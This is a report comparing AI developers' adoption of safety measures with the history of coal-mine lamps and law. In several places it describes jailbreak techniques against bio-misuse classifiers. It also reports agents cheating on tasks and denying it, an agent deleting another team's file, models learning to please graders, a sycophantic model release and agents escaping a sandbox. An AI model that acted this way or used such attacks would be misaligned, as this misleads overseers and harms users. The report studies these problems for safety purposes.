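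The effects of equipment and law are also hard to separate, because laws can make owners buy equipment. Murray and Silvestre place the decisive fall in British deaths from explosions in the 1890s, after safer lamps, ventilation and explosives had come into use. But from 1888 the law required lamps that were safe in the mine's air current, and some owners had kept the unshielded Davy lamp until shortly before then. If the law made those owners replace their lamps, the lives that the new lamps saved in their mines were due to the law as well.

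The early inspectors had much less power to bring this about. Belgium had a longer record of inspection, and Lord Wharncliffe, a former sceptic, told the Lords in 1849 that the results there had changed his mind. Over an unstated period, the number of Belgian miners had risen by 17 per cent while fatal accidents had fallen by 20 per cent, so fatal accidents per miner had fallen by about a third. But Belgium had also been testing and approving safety lamps since the 1830s, and the improvement may have owed as much to lamps as to inspectors.

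## Which AI safety measures are ready and who uses them

Coal owners could put a case around the Davy lamp to shield it from moving air decades before the law required lamps that were safe in such conditions. AI developers can be late in the same way only if they too have something that works. Among five measures often proposed for AI, classifiers that block help with biological weapons most resemble a working lamp. Anthropic began using them about four months after describing them, whereas OpenAI held back a text watermark for about three years after it was reportedly ready. Some developers also use outside testing, published safety frameworks, and protections for children and suicidal users, but there is less evidence of how much harm these prevent. Nobody has a proven way to ensure that very capable models have the goals their developers intend.

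### Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often defeat this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon. A classifier adds a second barrier. It is a separate model that reads the conversation and stops it if the content looks harmful.

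*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these systems. The developers first write plain-language rules about what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a set threshold.

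Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version blocked over 95 per cent of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. A large company could accept both increases, so the measure was arguably known and available when Anthropic published the results on 31 January 2025.

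Attackers later had more success. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had found four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each. Some attacks scattered a forbidden question through harmless text. Others made the model answer in coded language that seemed harmless when the classifier checked it without the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per query, but it cost about 50 per cent more to run. Davy's gauze involved a similar compromise, since a coarser mesh gave more light but less protection.

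Anthropic then reduced the computing required by screening all conversations with a very lightweight check and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The final system used one-fortieth of the computing of the more computationally intensive design. If the previous generation added 23.7 per cent to computing, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add about 0.9 per cent (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40). In a trial on real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although experts with automated tools had broken an intermediate version.

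Biologists can lose far more exchanges to refusals than the average of one in 2,000. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, repeatedly puts 542 biology questions to models from ten developers (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). Some questions are dangerous, while others are harmless but close to dangerous topics. In October 2026 one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless questions, and in early November it answered 57 per cent. Some of those refusals may have come from the model's own training rather than a classifier.

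These tests do not measure how many attacks the classifiers have prevented. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A classifier that makes a model harder to misuse may still prevent few attacks if would-be attackers lack materials or laboratory skill.

### How unevenly developers protect their models

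Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025, about four months after publication. Integration and testing could easily explain that interval, so there was almost no delay beyond that work. OpenAI also runs biological classifiers, which were part of the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026.

Other developers had weaker protection. The research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken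 for less than $300. An attack that worked on Grok in every field tested cost $58.

FAR.AI found that all the weaknesses belonged to known classes of attack, and that other developers already ran defences against them. Of the evidence on the five measures, this most strongly suggests that developers have left a known remedy unused. FAR.AI published its results eighteen months after Anthropic described its classifiers. If preparation takes four months, a developer still without comparable protection would have been fourteen months late. But FAR.AI also says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and if preparation takes a year, the delay falls to six months.

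Even those figures rest on the assumption that the weaker models lacked a comparable defence because their developers had not tried to build one. An easy jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards were poor, but not which safeguards it had. Anthropic also withheld some details of its method for security reasons, so its rivals could not simply copy the whole system.

Newer models have narrowed at least some of these differences. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security company's tests, attackers seeking help with biological weapons broke through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in 6.2 per cent of attempts in late 2026, compared with 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can still matter to someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be

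1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

or about 72 per cent for Gemini and 45 per cent for GPT. But one break may yield a single answer, which is much less useful to an attacker than the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI was looking for.

### Testing by outside bodies before release

A developer can let outside experts test a model before release for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testers can also examine versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot normally get. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so the practice has been usable for more than three and a half years.

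Pre-release testing by an outside group can improve a model, as a recent case shows. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' screening. With the biological classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, although earlier models had refused them all under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. The updated version with classifiers off refused every request.

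The versions with full safeguards had blocked all these requests from the start, so the weakness would have mattered only if someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio's work still strengthened a second layer of protection before release, and the fix took no more than a week.

OpenAI released the model 22 days after SecureBio first gained access. That schedule leaves testers little time, and the developer decides whom to invite and what to fix. A company may also be able to keep bad results private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed internal models at four companies, and according to a summary of the report, any of them could have withdrawn without a public note. Published results may therefore come disproportionately from companies with less to hide.

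Testing can also miss a weakness. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the American government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Whatever checks Anthropic made before release had not prevented the jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the jailbreak had been dealt with and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Anthropic has also used outside testers. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for testing the classifiers. Full adoption would mean adequate outside testing of every major release. Neither these examples nor METR's assessment shows that any developer does this.

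### Published safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for dangerous AI abilities. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025, 23 months after Anthropic's.

OpenAI now has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's guidance page *EU AI Act* explains that this framework builds on the Preparedness Framework and sets out how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had also announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but was not releasing it, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare with the companies' rules.

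No one has directly measured how much harm frameworks prevent. The best evidence is that some have led to action. Sharma and colleagues say they developed the classifiers as part of Anthropic's framework commitments. The company published those commitments about twenty months before it put the classifiers into service. But the commitments depended on what a model could do, so the interval counts as delay only for any time when a model dangerous enough to need the classifiers was in use without them.

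Conditional rules leave much to the judgement of the company that wrote them. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities can follow its framework fully and still leave out a safeguard. A mines Act of 1872 similarly required locked lamps only in workings that approached a likely accumulation of gas, so someone had to decide where gas was likely. Publishing a framework also proves little by itself, since Grok 4.5's safeguards were broken for $58 almost a year after the final version of xAI's framework appeared.

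### Watermarks in generated text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence and picks among them at random. Watermarking uses a secret key and the preceding words to generate that randomness, so anyone with the key can later check whether the choices fit the pattern. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the methods in use descend from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

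In Aaronson's scheme, the key gives each possible next word a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the program chooses the word with the largest value of

*r*^(1/*p*)

Each word still appears with its normal probability, but the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the chosen word's *r* averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text written without the key. A detector that averaged these numbers would need about sixteen such choices to catch half of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of others. When only one word fits, its *r* averages 1/2 with or without the watermark, so it gives no evidence of a watermark. Watermarks are therefore weak in short texts, mathematics and computer code.

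OpenAI's own tests show the same limits. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and 95 per cent of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI set the detector to flag 1 per cent of unmarked passages by mistake. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 per cent. A text watermark can therefore identify much unedited AI text, but somebody who wants to hide the text's origin can remove the watermark fairly easily.

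Google showed that a major developer could run a text watermark at scale. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on some Gemini chatbot traffic and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses. It published the method in 2024. By August 2026 Google was watermarking most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

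OpenAI began earlier but took much longer. Willison (2024), discussing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from August of that year, wrote that OpenAI had evidently had working prototypes for a couple of years. A survey for OpenAI in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, almost 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. The company decided against using the technology after it had been ready for nearly a year.

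OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026, after European law had begun to require machine-readable marks. For certain models, it let business customers and programmers who use the API, its interface for software, switch on a watermark that is off by default. It also promised to mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union over the following weeks, but did not promise to make this the default elsewhere. It limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

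The interval before OpenAI first offered the watermark depends on the starting date.

| Starting date | What existed | Interval to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Aaronson's proposal and OpenAI's early prototypes | About 4 years |
| Second half of 2023 | A tool that was reportedly ready for use | About 3 years |
| 2024 | Google's published method, tested on live traffic | About 2 years |

The fairest date from which to count OpenAI's delay is the second half of 2023, because a prototype is not necessarily fit for use. Allowing six months for preparation would leave a delay of about two and a half years. That is long for a company that had already built the tool, but the watermark was a weaker device than a shielded Davy lamp. Editing could defeat it, false alarms could lead to unfair accusations, and students who wanted to cheat could use a model without one. OpenAI's *Our approach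 to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. A study for the European Commission (2026) likewise found existing techniques promising but in need of further development. OpenAI therefore refused to adopt a usable measure for years, but it is less clear that the measure would have been effective.

Anthropic is adopting text watermarking more broadly. It says that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will mark text from the first day, and it plans to apply the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for developers to bring older models into line with the European rules. Compliance would extend watermarking to models already in use, but the deadline alone does not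 show that developers complied.

### Protections for children and suicidal users

Chatbot developers can train a model to recognise signs of suicidal thinking and direct the user to a crisis line. They can also estimate users' ages, restrict what children see, and give parents some control over an account. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents can set hours when a teenager may not use the service, and they may receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. But the teenager has to agree to link their account to the parent's and can unlink it later.

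OpenAI announced a system for estimating users' ages in September 2025 but did not begin introducing it until January 2026. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be adults, but this rule protects children only if the company can find and remove younger users.

Tests from 2025 show some benefit. In a study by the research institute RAND, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, running each question 100 times on each chatbot. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions clinicians considered most dangerous, but they handled intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. That October, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. The company had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long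 conversations, a problem that a test of single questions would miss. Neither result shows whether fewer users came to harm.

OpenAI introduced the parental controls 34 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Even allowing six months for preparation, the delay was 28 months. This looks like a clearer delay than the watermark, because phones and games consoles already had parental controls, so OpenAI did not need a scientific advance to offer them, and they would have inconvenienced few adults. But good evidence that they work for chatbots is lacking, especially for teenagers who do not want their parents involved.

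### What different cheating rates can show

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one test, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with each variant run five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

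Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and how these companies train their models probably contributed. But Google's newer models had much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Models from one developer can therefore differ almost as much as the best and worst models in the test.

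To show that Google left a known remedy unused, someone would have to identify what made the best models cheat less and show that Google could have used it. OpenAI may have used an unpublished training method. Gemini 3.8 Flash may also differ from the best models in size, cost or general ability, any of which could affect how it handles these tasks. Some models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Similarly, a comparison of deaths in two collieries cannot show which had the better lamp unless someone also checks the lamps, the gas and the ventilation.

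The FAR.AI results support a stronger conclusion about jailbreaks than is possible for cheating, because they connect known attacks to defences already in use. Nobody has made a similar connection for cheating. If Google trained an otherwise identical model with OpenAI's method and its cheating rate fell sharply, that would be good evidence that the remedy transfers. Any delay in adoption could then be counted from when Google knew of the method and could use it.

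Even the best developers have not eliminated cheating by their models. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported tests for cheating, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor checked their reasoning and actions, but it could miss cases, so its counts were minimums. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

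### Problems with no proven remedy

Cheating is a visible form of a deeper problem. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but a model can score well either because it has learned the goal they intended or because it has learned to satisfy whoever does the grading. The two kinds of model can look identical on work that people can check. As models take on work that people cannot fully check, good test results become weaker evidence that a model will behave as intended.

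None of the five measures solves this. A classifier can stop a model from giving dangerous advice without changing its goals. Outside testers can observe the model for a few weeks but cannot be sure it will behave the same way afterwards. A framework can require a developer to act on warning signs, but the developer still needs an effective way to respond. Nobody has shown that any training method reliably gives very capable models the intended goals.

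This problem has no equivalent of the safety lamp. The situation is closer to 1812, when mine owners knew that firedamp exploded but had no practical lamp that was safe in it. Critics could still fault a developer for spending too little on the search for a remedy, just as the Sunderland Society lost more than a year in its search for a safe light. They could also argue that developers should not build very capable models until they have a remedy. A record of how quickly companies adopt finished devices cannot settle these disputes about research and acceptable risk.

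Measures that developers already use still have smaller gaps. No text watermark reliably survives a thorough rewrite, and no classifier has proved secure against every skilled attacker. These gaps could count as delay if a developer keeps using an old classifier after a better one becomes available, but not if nobody knows how to fix the weakness.

The table gives the main evidence for each measure. Its intervals use different starting points, so they are not a ranking of developers.

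| Measure | Evidence that it works | Known use | Interval to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against biological misuse | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's 2026 system | Anthropic and OpenAI; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 had weak safeguards in July 2026 | About 4 months from Anthropic's paper to its first use |
| Outside testing before release | SecureBio found weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI corrected them | OpenAI and Anthropic in particular cases; regular use across all releases not shown | None to calculate, because the first demonstration was also a use |
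| Published safety frameworks | No direct measurement of harm prevented; Anthropic's led to work on classifiers | Published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 23 months from Anthropic's framework to xAI's final version |
| Text watermarks | About 80 per cent detection in 200-token psychology passages, but 17 per cent after a quarter of the words changed | Google on most AI text; Anthropic committed to marking new models; OpenAI optional in its API, with EU use promised | About 3 years from OpenAI's reportedly ready tool to its first offer |
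| Protections for children and suicidal users | Better responses in tests; no proof of fewer injuries or deaths | OpenAI's parental controls since September 2025; Anthropic limits Claude to adults | 34 months from ChatGPT's launch to parental controls |
| A way to ensure very capable models have the intended goals | None proven | Nothing to adopt | Cannot begin until a remedy exists |

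## Whether the same causes delay AI developers

Coal owners were slowest to adopt precautions that cost them money and mainly protected other people. The closest parallel among AI developers is the fear of losing users, which probably helped keep OpenAI's text watermark unreleased for about three years. Competition adds to that fear, although in September 2026 the heads of four leading developers publicly backed a slower pace. A lack of liability is a much weaker reason for delay than it was in coal, because injured families and state governments now sue AI companies. Binding laws also came sooner for AI than for coal, but the American ones mostly require developers to write and follow their own rules.

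### The cost of a safeguard

The price of computing explains little of any delay by AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with weapons, added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. Its 2026 design probably adds about 1 per cent. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running models, the earlier version would have cost about $2.4 billion a year and the later one would cost about $100 million. The earlier price could have deterred a company, but Anthropic began using classifiers before it had the cheaper design.

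AI models rarely refuse harmless requests on average, but these refusals hurt some customers badly. In SecureBio's latest tests, one Anthropic model still failed to answer about two in five harmless biology questions. A biologist who gets that many refusals has good reason to try a rival's model.

The most important difference from coal on cost is that AI users are free to leave. The yearly bond made it hard for a northern miner who earned less by a dim lamp to work elsewhere. AI users who dislike a safeguard can switch within minutes, and the developer then bears its cost. Developers therefore have a stronger motive than coal owners had to leave out an annoying safeguard, but also a stronger motive to make it less annoying.

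In a survey by OpenAI, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. If those people cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by about 6 per cent, assuming they used it as much as the average user. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a company could reasonably worry about a loss of that size.

OpenAI's managers have also worried that a safer chatbot would lose users. The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes an October 2025 memo in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. It does not prove that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to reach that goal.

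Holding back a finished model costs money too, though developers do not publish how much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Some fixes are quick. OpenAI needed at most a week to correct the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and a delay that short is expensive mainly if a rival is about to release something better.

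### Release habits and the standing of safety staff

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it released the update because automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It promised that concerns about behaviour could in future block a release even when the measurements looked good.

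That is fair evidence of a habit, because OpenAI trusted its usual measurements over the judgement of people it had asked to check the model. It also suggests that a developer can correct a habit quickly once the harm is visible.

Safety researchers at OpenAI have also lost out on resources. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

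By 2026, people with more authority were saying similar things. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means giving a model the intended goals, and scaling means building larger and more capable models. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. By pausing, OpenAI showed that it did not always put speed first.

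Custom is probably a weaker cause of delay in AI than it was in coal. British engineers stayed loyal to the Guibal fan for years after a better one appeared, and a colliery might buy a fan only once in decades. AI developers release models every few months and can change their procedure each time. The effects of custom are also hard to separate from those of competition. If a company cuts testing short because a rival is about to release a model, competition is the better explanation. Custom would be the better explanation if a company skipped a cheap, quick test with no rival close behind, but none of these cases fits that description.

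### Who pays when a chatbot does harm

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) names the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faced dozens of private suits.

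The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests its products (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally do not require a state to prove that a product caused a particular death. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

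OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young people. All the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

No court has ruled on these claims, but similar suits have been expensive for Meta. In August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says such suits had won much less from Meta, $942 million, perhaps because it counts different cases. After the settlement, Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar protections, and OpenAI now also wants rules for the whole industry. Such rules benefit a company that has to pay for a safeguard,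 because its rivals must pay for it too.

The timing of some safeguards suggests that lawsuits speed them up. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT 34 days later, almost three years after releasing it. The suit may not have been the only reason, because regulators were also pressing OpenAI and the company may have begun the work before it was sued.

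Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had a similar experience. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and that November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so the courts did not make a final decision on how far a chatbot company is liable for a user's death.

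The threat of damages deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. Character.AI was once worth more than $1 billion, but it declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer bid a little over $32 million for its platform.

For example, suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that removed the risk would save society an average of $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose, so the precaution would save it only $100 million a year on average. If the precaution costs $500 million a year, a developer that cares only about money will turn it down, even if the courts would hold it fully liable.

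The law already treats AI developers much more harshly for harms to identifiable users than it treated coal owners, who for most of the nineteenth century rarely had to compensate a dead miner's family. But liability does much less to speed up the adoption of a safeguard such as a text watermark. If a student passes off AI writing as their own, it would be hard for anyone to show that the lack of a watermark caused them a loss.

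### A model of a race

Even a company that wants to be careful may skip precautions if a careless rival would otherwise overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

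Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

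*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The table, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* equal to 1, also covers cases in which teams know their own capability or every team's.

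| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In all these cases, the danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It falls when teams know less about each other, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. The danger also depends on how much capability matters. If *μ* is 2, capability counts for more than cutting corners, and two hostile teams that know nothing about each other choose complete safety.

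Nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, that every precaution slows its builder, and that teams face no courts, laws or customers who prefer a safe product. Those assumptions might suit a race to build an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, but they fit the safeguards now in use less well. Several developers sell competing models at the same time, and a classifier that adds 1 per cent to the computing required hardly slows a company down.

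People inside the industry describe a race. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. In a January 2026 essay, extracted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive predicted that the race would make it "increasingly hard to focus" on the risk of AI acting against human wishes, and called legislation the only solution.

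OpenAI's decision to pause training is evidence against a pure race, since the company stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much pausing slowed its progress.

There is no good evidence that competition between collieries delayed the adoption of any safety device, so the belief that competition delays AI developers in adopting safety measures has to be based on evidence about AI.

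### The lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In the race model, such an agreement could spare every team from having to cut corners. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time, as the critic Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and would keep its lead if every developer slowed down equally.

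Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for one. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

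On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked documents. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

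The plaintiffs complain that subscribers get less for their money when rival companies agree to hold back. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The companies could answer that separate statements of support for an idea do not amount to an agreement.

Federal officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The title of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, gives the administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern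 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to work together than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. For instance, the authorities can review a company's plan in advance and say whether they would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

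Antitrust law could stop developers from agreeing to delay more capable models, but it is a poor excuse for not adopting a known safeguard. Google watermarked its models' text and OpenAI offered parental controls without needing a rival's consent. Coal owners were in almost the opposite legal position, since the northern owners' cartel could have agreed openly on safety standards.

### What the law requires

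American states now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which many of them previously did by choice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois's SB 315 will go further, as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

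The European Union's AI Act covers more of what developers do. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies.
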